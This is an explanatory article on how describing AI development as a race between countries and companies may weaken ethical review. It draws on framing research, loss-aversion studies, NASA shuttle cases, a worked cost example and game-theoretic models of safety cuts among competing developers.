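# The "AI Race" Framing and Its Effect on Ethical Review

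## What does it mean to call AI development a race?

Race framing means describing artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest that someone will win and the others will lose. Politicians, executives and journalists often talk this way, mostly about the United States and China, but sometimes about companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Critics object that the language makes any pause look like a step towards losing, and they worry most about pauses for ethical review. Ethical review means any step at which someone may question, change, delay or stop an AI project because of possible harm, including safety testing before release. Rules, meaning government laws and regulations, are separate, although people use the race to argue against both.

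### What a frame is

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used definition of framing in 1993, which the Willamette University web page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces. A speaker frames a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them "more salient", or easier to notice. This promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what to do about it. Framing can influence listeners without giving them any new facts. Someone who cares about both safety and national strength will still care about both after hearing that the country is in a race, but may now give national strength more weight.

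The size and even the direction of a metaphor's effect on people's judgments can be hard to predict. *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants read a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The article described either a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change. Readers of the war version felt the most urgency and risk and were the most willing to conserve, readers of the race version the least, and readers of the plain version tended to fall in between. A race against climate change has no rival country, so the finding may not carry over to a race against China, but it does show that changing a metaphor can change people's judgments.

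### What the word "race" implies

AI development does not neatly fit any of these features of an ordinary race: a finish line, a ranking at every moment, one winner at the end, and speed as the only thing that counts.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the space race had an obvious end, a flag on the Moon, and that AI development has none. Even people who believe in the race disagree about where it ends. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that officials under President Biden came to worry about which country would first build AI that matches human abilities across the board. David Sacks, who became White House AI adviser under President Trump, held that winning means the world runs on "the American technology stack". These goals support opposite policies, since it makes sense to keep advanced chips from China if the prize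 is a single breakthrough, but to sell them if the prize is market share.

Which country leads depends on what is measured. American companies lead in spending on data centres, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, according to a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in Transformer. Arbel and Tokson challenge the idea of a single winner, arguing that rivals copy AI advances too quickly for a lead to last. They grant, however, that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making equipment have lasted for decades.

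Of the things the word "race" implies, the need for speed bears most directly on ethical review. Arbel and Tokson quote the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, who reasoned that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not fully match those of its users. If that premise is accepted, time spent on testing becomes much harder to justify.

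### Three contests under one name

AI companies compete for customers, investment and staff. Competition is strongest among frontier companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. These companies often act in the hope of gaining a first-mover advantage by reaching a market or a capability before their rivals. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) noted that industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

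People often describe states' competition for economic and military power as an arms race, a contest in which rival states build up military power in response to each other. The term became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors tried to outbuild one another in warships, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. Scholars use it more strictly than headline writers do. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at once, driven by their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate that AI research and development accounted for $5 billion of the US defence budget in 2020, or about 0.7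 per cent, and concluded that no AI arms race existed.

That figure is old now. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which must be based on a narrower way of counting. That is growth of about 31 per cent a year, but Wallace's threshold concerns military spending as a whole, of which AI was still a small part. Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Stefka Schmid and colleagues also looked for a middle position in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025). According to a summary by their research group, PEASEC, they found that states mix economic and security interests with a wish for status, and rarely use the opportunities for cooperation that exist.

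The remaining contest is to build AI that equals and then exceeds human abilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence would be far more capable still. The idea of a single winner is most plausible in this contest because, if AI systems could improve AI, each generation might speed up the next and a small lead might grow into a decisive one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would keep growing, because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity.

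People easily confuse the race between companies with the race between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race to AGI is in practice "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". If that is right, an American company may shorten a safety test because of a domestic competitor and defend the decision by citing competition with China.

### Ethical review, and who can stop a launch

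Ethical review takes several forms, which differ in how much power they give reviewers. The table describes the usual arrangement, though it varies between companies.

| Form | What happens | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Staff, outside experts or both discuss a project and give advice | The executives who receive the advice; the board itself only if its terms include a veto |
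| Impact assessment | The project team writes down who might suffer harm, how badly, and what would reduce it | The manager who has to sign it; sometimes a regulator, where the law requires an assessment |
| Adversarial testing ("red-teaming") | Testers try to make the system do something harmful | Whoever receives the test results; the testers can seldom block a launch themselves |
| Release approval | A senior manager or committee decides whether the system goes out | That manager or committee, unless the chief executive or directors overrule them |

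People who look for harm often lack the power to stop a launch. They have to persuade someone who is also responsible for the schedule and revenue, and who has views about what rivals are doing.

Review can also exist only on paper. Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or bodies to protect or improve an organisation's reputation without changing what it does. For example, a company might announce a board of distinguished outsiders but never send it a project that the board might reject. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice, and it requires no bad faith. Suppose a company's policy prescribes four weeks of testing for each new model, and everyone sincerely supports it, but teams regularly finish in one week because the launch date will not move. Competitive pressure could produce this kind of gap.

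### How the framing spread

Talk of an AI race is older than the current rivalry over chatbots, and some early users of the phrase meant it as a warning. In a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, AI and robotics researchers urged the world to prevent a "global AI arms race". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University later searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for language that presented AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most writers used the language to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the framing itself. Three English-language outlets are a narrow sample, but the early peak suggests that talk of an AI race did not start with China.

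China became a definite rival in the AI race in 2017, when its government published the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fear of losing the race began then. Soon after, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Officials were not yet unanimous. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it".

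After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people expected the winner of the AI race to gain more. According to Transformer, senior members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI, and the ideas gained ground in Washington that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting dominance. The administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a month before ChatGPT appeared, so these ideas reinforced an existing policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also dates the spread of the race as an argument against regulation to 2022.

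In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed competitively with American ones using a small fraction of the computing power observers had assumed necessary. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans they had fallen behind. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare this with coverage by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere to put China in front. Both countries therefore use the language of a race, although Chinese policy documents are more restrained than Xinhua was. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy.

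In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. When a reporter asked President Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he responded with the race framing, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collects similar remarks from that time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said that American prosperity and safety depend on winning.

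*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on September 26 Trump told reporters the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", again because it was leading. Schumer had used the fear of falling behind as a reason to press on, and Trump used the country's lead as one. When AI development is seen as a race, slowing down looks unwise from any position. The framing did not rule out diplomacy, however. The same day, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI by November.

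### Competition and talk of competition

Competition can weaken ethical review through incentives alone. If a rival is about to launch a similar product, a company that spends another month on testing may lose customers, whether or not anyone uses the word "race". Schedule pressure can have the same effect without any talk of a foreign rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Because of schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

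Talk of a race can weaken review further by changing what people believe about those incentives, such as how close the rival is, how much the loser stands to lose, and whether the rival would agree to wait. Suppose that a month's delay for testing would cost a company $10 million in lost sales. If its executives have come to believe that the winner takes the whole market, they may put the cost at $100 million, even though neither the rival nor the test has changed. Scharre denied that an AI arms race existed but warned that the perception of one could lead militaries to cut corners on testing. Chatham House (2023), the London think tank, likewise warned that a race-like posture could lead states to sidestep ethical principles when an advantage seemed urgent enough.

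Talk of a race may also have no effect on the decision. Arbel and Tokson allow that the race may put real pressure on AI companies or may merely give them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. A company that had already decided to skip a test can cite China afterwards. Without the race language, that company would lose its excuse but still skip the test.

Talk of a race can create competition, so the two are hard to separate in practice. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending, trade restrictions and new institutions, then point to these as proof that the race is real. Rival governments see the spending and may respond with their own. A launch that follows a shortened review is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the language alone. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to hold the competition fixed and vary only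 how people describe it.

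## How can talk of a race make ethical review look like a cost?

Critics of the race framing describe a series of steps by which it could turn people against ethical review. Psychologists and management researchers have studied several of these steps, mostly outside AI. The other steps, and the claim that the steps follow one another, rest on argument alone.

### Time becomes the scarce good

In an ordinary product decision, a manager can delay a launch to improve the product, but in a race only speed counts. Abiri describes an extreme version of this view among officials and AI companies, in which an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Someone who took this literally would have no reason to wait for the results of a safety test, because no result could justify a month's delay. This is Abiri's characterisation, and few of those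 officials and companies would put it so baldly.

Safety work is an obvious place to make cuts. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, and that a race would take time and money away from safety research.

The cost of a review is also much easier to see than its benefit. A manager can work out the cost of a late launch from a calendar and a sales forecast, but nobody can point to a harm that a review prevented. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, found a similar imbalance in more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and chemicals. Managers who were missing a target could either press people to work harder or set aside time for maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. Most relied on pressure. Skipping maintenance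 raised output at once because the machines kept running, and breakdowns began only after a "grace period". By then the company was further behind and needed more shortcuts. Improvements to something as complex as product development could take several years to show results.

These cases are good evidence that deadlines lead well-meaning managers to neglect prevention. But they concern production and product development, and the pressure came from internal targets and customers' demands, not from talk of a race. Ethical review may be even easier to neglect, because a factory that skips maintenance eventually suffers the breakdowns itself, while the harm from a skipped ethical review may fall on people outside the company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the related argument that competition in AI leaves less time for careful safety work that might take years to show results, but it does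 not test this.

### Falling behind feels like a loss

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists express it as a coefficient. Someone with a coefficient of 2 would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $100 unless it could also win them at least $200. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists smaller coefficients from earlier reviews: 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. On average, people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but how much more depends on the setting.

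Whether something counts as a loss depends on the starting point. If a company launches in June instead of May, its managers could simply see this as starting to earn a month later. If they think they are leading a race, they may see the same delay as losing the lead, and loss aversion gives that loss extra weight.

This argument has a gap, because the harm that a review might prevent is also a loss. If managers doubled the weight of both losses, the comparison between them would stay the same. Loss aversion would bias managers against review only if they saw losing the lead as their own loss and the possible harm as remote or someone else's. That is plausible when the harm would fall on the public, but research on gambles and shopping does not establish it.

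*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave when a rival pulls ahead. The analysis covers 338 people who played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The more often a player chose the unsafe option, the greater their chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so nobody knew how long the race would run.

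Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose the unsafe option about as often as those who faced 60 per cent. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were roughly 80 per cent higher after a rival's unsafe move.

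Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen safely, the effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who are behind may also take risks because they have no other chance of catching up, even if they are not loss averse. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word "race" from the effect of the competition.

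### The burden of proof moves

Every review needs a rule for what to do when the results are inconclusive, as they often are with a new AI system. A company might launch only if testers have shown that the system is acceptably safe, or it might launch unless they have shown that it is dangerous. Given the same inconclusive results, the company would wait under the first rule and launch under the second. Critics argue that talk of a race favours the second rule, because it makes launching the normal course and waiting an exception that someone has to defend.

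Two well-documented examples come from NASA, which was under pressure from a schedule, not a rival. In January 1986, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended a delay because they feared that cold weather would affect the rubber seals. A NASA manager asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers lacked the data to prove that the cold was dangerous, and their own managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

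In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of another shuttle, *Columbia*, during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the damage, and managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard to do without seeing the damage. *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, and seven more people died.

In both cases engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. But people remember these decisions because they ended in disaster. NASA may have used the same standard before many flights that landed safely, so we cannot infer from these two cases how often reversing the burden of proof leads to harm. The claim that race framing reverses this burden in AI companies is still an argument by analogy. Requiring absolute proof of safety would not work either, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI system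 will never hurt anyone, and a company that demanded such proof would never launch.

### Ethics drops out of view

People may also stop noticing the ethical side of a decision. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argued in *Ethical Fading* that this happens through self-deception, which four things encourage: euphemisms, a slippery slope of small steps, mistakes about what caused an outcome, and limits that come from how people see themselves.

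Euphemism is the form of self-deception easiest to connect with race framing. Suppose a team meets to discuss whether a chatbot might encourage a vulnerable teenager to self-harm. If the agenda calls the item "time to market" or "national competitiveness", the team may spend an hour on it without mentioning teenagers, even though everyone there cares about them. The slippery slope could matter too. A company that shortens its review from six weeks to five for one urgent launch may treat five weeks as normal the next time. Tenbrunsel and Messick expected ethics training to have limited effect as long as it ignored this kind of self-deception, because people won't apply the training to a question they don't recognise as ethical.

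*Stumbling into bad behavior*, a newspaper essay by Ann Tenbrunsel and Max Bazerman, describes an experiment that supports part of this idea. Participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced no fine. According to the essay, the fine led people to see an ethical choice as a financial one.

The experiment changed the participants' incentives as well as their view of the decision, so it does not isolate the effect of how a decision is described. Still, the explanation is fairly persuasive, because a fine ought to have discouraged cheating. If a small fine can make people think about money instead of right and wrong, talk of a huge market or a hostile rival might do so too, but the experiment did not test that. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) uses the same line of thought to support the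 view that some unethical behaviour is unintended. It is less clear how much noticing a moral issue changes what people do, an effect that *Moral sensitivity in business* describes as "empirically rather unexplored".

Some people who cite the race are still thinking about ethics. An official who believes that a dictatorship would misuse advanced AI may see speed as a moral duty and accept a shorter review for that reason. Reminding this official of the ethical stakes would probably change nothing, though it might help someone who had stopped noticing them.

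### Staff stop raising concerns

Employees who notice a problem may not report it because they expect managers to ignore them or fear being punished. Management researchers call this organisational silence. Race framing could encourage it by making managers' response predictable. If the chief executive tells staff every week that the company must not slow down, an engineer with a vague worry about a new model may decide there is no point in mentioning it.

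Managers can be unaware of the pressure their staff feel, as apparently happened at NASA before the *Columbia* accident. Headquarters had distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date of an important later launch. According to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the accident investigation, found that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot.

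*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies these ideas to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that competition shortens the time for discussion, splits responsibility among departments, and leaves reviewers in advisory positions without influence. Frimpong worked alone from public documents and chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had disputes over AI ethics. Without a company under less pressure for comparison, the study can describe how competition might weaken review but cannot show that it does. AI practitioners who took part in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) likewise described workplaces that put speed and measurable results ahead of ethical reflection.

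If employees report fewer concerns, reviewers will find fewer problems, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the reviews are a waste of time. The next review might then be even shorter. This loop is speculative, but it resembles one that Repenning and Sterman found with maintenance, where each shortcut made the next harder to avoid.

### A six-week review, with and without the race

An invented example shows how much difference one claim about a race can make. A company has a new AI model ready to sell. An ethical review would take six weeks and cost $10 million a week in lost sales, or $60 million in total. The review has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a harm worth $2 billion, so its expected benefit is $100 million, which is $40 million more than its cost.

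Then someone at the meeting points out that the company is in a race for a market worth $100 billion, and suggests that the delay creates a 1 per cent chance of losing it. One per cent of $100 billion is $1 billion, which the company now adds to the cost of the review.

| | Without the race | With the race |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales during the review | $60 million | $60 million |
| Expected loss of the market | Not counted | $1 billion |
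| Total expected cost | $60 million | $1.06 billion |
| Expected harm prevented | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net value of the review | +$40 million | −$960 million |

The model, the review and the possible harm are the same as before, but the review would now need a 53 per cent chance, rather than 5 per cent, of preventing the $2 billion harm to be worthwhile.

The speaker did not even need to suggest a chance as high as 1 per cent. If *p* is the chance that the review prevents a harm of size *H*, *C* is the ordinary cost of delay, and *q* is the added chance of losing a market worth *V*, the review pays only when

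*pH* > *C* + *qV*.

The review therefore stops being worth its cost once *q* exceeds (*pH* − *C*) / *V*. In this example, that is $40 million divided by $100 billion, or 0.04 per cent (one chance in 2,500). The review would look like a net loss if someone guessed 0.1 per cent, but worthwhile if they guessed 0.01 per cent. Nobody at the meeting could tell which guess was better, because estimating such a small chance from experience would take records of thousands of similar delays.

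A larger prize makes the problem worse. If the market were worth $1 trillion, a one in 25,000 chance of losing it would be enough for the review to fail. Race framing can defeat almost any review this way, because it combines a probability that nobody has tested with a prize so large that almost any probability is enough.

The calculation is also easy to get wrong in a way that favours launching. Only the *extra* chance of losing that the delay causes should count. If the company already had a 30 per cent chance of losing the market, and the delay would raise that to 30.01 per cent, the relevant figure is 0.01 percentage points. A speaker who warns that the company "could easily lose" may be thinking of the full 30 per cent.

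Counting a huge and unlikely loss on only one side is also inconsistent. A technology that can create a $100 billion market may also do $100 billion of damage. If the review has a separate 1 per cent chance of preventing damage on that scale, its expected benefit rises by $1 billion, which restores the original advantage of $40 million. The meeting might never consider this possibility, because the damage has no date, no department is responsible for it, and whoever mentions it will have to prove it.

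The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a rival takes the market, the company loses $100 billion, but the rival gains much of it and customers still get a product. For society as a whole, most of that loss may disappear while the $2 billion harm remains, so a review can be worthwhile for the public even when it is a bad investment for the company.

### When the risk of losing is real

Defenders of the race framing can accept this arithmetic and still point out that one chance in 2,500 is very small. The true chance that six weeks will matter must sometimes be higher. A start-up may have only two months of money left, or a government may be about to award a ten-year contract. Some products become more useful as more people use them, so an early leader attracts everyone else. In such cases the first-mover advantage is real, and a manager would be wrong to ignore it.

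The stakes may be higher still for governments. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of advanced AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They mean this as a criticism, but accepting some risk could be the better choice if a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as losing control and a delay would make that victory much more likely. The disagreement would then be about how likely and how bad each outcome is.

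Even if the risk of losing is real, the company needs evidence for it, just as the reviewers need evidence for their 5 per cent. The company can ask which rival is close to launching and how many customers it lost itself the last time it was late. It can also check whether the rival still has its own tests to finish, in which case six weeks of review may shorten the lead by much less than six weeks. Later evidence on whether delays lose leads also bears on this estimate. If the risk is substantial, the company may still be able to run the most important tests in two weeks, or release the model to a small group of customers while the other tests continue.

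## Would competitors cut safety even if nobody spoke of a race?

Formal models are one way to find out, because they leave out talk of a race. In these simplified games, each competitor knows what it stands to gain or lose and chooses whatever serves it best, so any cuts to safety result from the incentives. Competitors do cut safety in most of these models, but often only when the danger is moderate or a rival is close. Real companies and governments have to guess how large the danger is and how close their rivals are, and talk of a race could change their guesses.

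### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any safety it gives up raises its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose safety level *s*, the AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

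Armstrong and colleagues model a team that values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. They call *e* "enmity", but it measures how much worse it is for the team to lose to a safe rival than to win, which need not involve hostility. At *e* = 0, the team does not mind who builds the safe AI, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose most of its customers to the winner has a high *e* even if its managers like the rival.

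Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival has two options. It can stay behind, in which case the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. Or it can win by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − *D*, which is worth about *s* − *D*. The rival has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

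*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, the highest level of safety that the rival will not undercut. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose full safety and still win. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

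In the last row, if the leader kept full safety, the rival would gain by cutting its own. It would get only 0.2 by staying behind, but nearly 0.8 by winning with safety just under 0.8. The leader would then cut its safety to get back in front, the rival would cut further, and this would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.25. At that point the rival could win only with safety below 0.05, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. Both teams end up worse off than if they had kept full safety, as the leader's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.25 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.05.

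Competition alone is therefore enough to reduce safety in this model, provided that losing is bad for a team and its rival is close. The exact percentages mean little, because nobody can measure enmity on such a scale. The model also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, but some of it, such as making a system more reliable, may help sell the product.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the overall chance of disaster when capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum. When that maximum is 0.5, their formulas give these results:

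| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 75% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 90% | 92% |

More enmity between teams and more information both increase the danger here. More teams generally increase it too, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

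### How talk of a race could change the result

The leader's safety depends only on the lead and the enmity, and people can misjudge both. Believing that the winner takes everything raises perceived enmity, and hearing that a rival is only months behind shrinks the perceived lead. With enmity at 0.4, halving the perceived lead from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubling perceived enmity instead would have the same effect.

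Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but in the two-team calculation the *rival's* enmity limits the leader's safety, because the leader has to consider what the rival would risk to win. An American company that believed a Chinese competitor would take any risk to win might therefore cut its own safety, even if it cared little which of them won. Suppose the American company's lead is 0.2 and the competitor's enmity is 0.2, but the American company believes that enmity is 0.8. It would choose safety of 0.25, when it would also have won with full safety.

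Armstrong and colleagues treated enmity as something people can change, and suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. If cooperation can lower enmity, hostile talk could plausibly raise it. But they did not study language, so we cannot use their model to estimate by how much.

Real politicians may not reason like the teams in the model. If they did, a leader who felt further ahead would be more willing to spend time on safety, but President Trump gave America's lead over China as a reason not to slow down.

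### When danger makes developers careful

Cutting safety also endangers the developer, and if the danger is great enough, self-interest favours caution. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this as a race with many rounds. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move *v* times as fast, but with probability *r* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. Developers in a large population race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

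When the final prize is large and close, it matters far more than the income from each round, and two thresholds determine the result. If everyone is unsafe, the race ends *v* times sooner, so the prize is worth *v* times as much per round. But a developer keeps it only with probability 1 − *r*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when *v*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, or

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

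For an individual developer, being unsafe has a further attraction. Two safe developers share the prize, but an unsafe one who meets a safe one takes all of it. Because of this temptation, safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is higher still:

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

| Risk of a setback | What developers do | What would pay them best as a group |
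|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut safety | Cutting safety |
| 33% to 78% | Cut safety | Keeping to safety |
| Above 78% | Keep to safety | Keeping to safety |

Regulation would help the developers themselves only in the middle range. That range grows as more teams join, because an unsafe team becomes more likely to win. In short races with several teams, the range in which developers act safely by choice disappears.

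These results include only developers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which developers share the damage from each other's setbacks, and the thresholds for short races did not change. Neither version includes harm to the public, so the first row of the table does not show that society benefits when developers cut safety, even at low risk.

The length of the race also matters. In one example from Han and colleagues, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market pays 4 per round. Over 100 rounds the prize adds 100 per round, so winning it matters most. Over a million rounds it adds only 0.01 per round, and developers do better by protecting their regular income. Safe strategies usually prevail in such long races, and in some cases developers were more cautious than was good for them.

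A developer's behaviour could depend on whether it believes AGI is two years away or thirty. Han and colleagues acknowledged that rhetoric about the race, and about how close AGI is, might strongly affect the outcome, but left studying this effect for future work. A company that wrongly believed AGI was close could start cutting safety even if nothing about its rivals had changed.

Some critics doubt that racing benefits even those who do it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It disputes these payoffs, arguing that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, countries would race only if they misjudged their own interests,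 and race framing could encourage that misjudgement.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) holds that the United States and China are acting rationally in minimizing the time and computing power they devote to safety. But it also argues that competitors undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. As evidence, it cites AI companies that closed their safety teams. The closures fit this account, but also cost-cutting or an internal dispute, so they cannot show whether the companies were responding to real incentives or to an exaggerated fear.

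### More companies, less safety

A company's budget can force it to choose between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between the two. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance of catastrophe. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

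Beyond a certain market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an explanation published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had raced, so leaving the race would not protect it. Suppose a company thinks its rivals have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it dropped out, it would still face most of that danger and would lose any chance of the prize.

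This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. Even executives who understand the danger and aren't fooled by talk of a race could have no reason to stop on their own. According to Bueno de Mesquita, companies may also support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Extra money always speeds up development, and in a crowded market it makes the race more dangerous. But when only a few companies are competing, they may spend enough of the money on safety to reduce the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a market that small.

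Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons companies move too fast. They are competing for a prize, and a catastrophe would hurt them all, so each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for all three to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

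Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between these two probabilities. That figure depends on which reason is removed first, because the contest and the shared danger reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent and the shared danger accounts for the rest.

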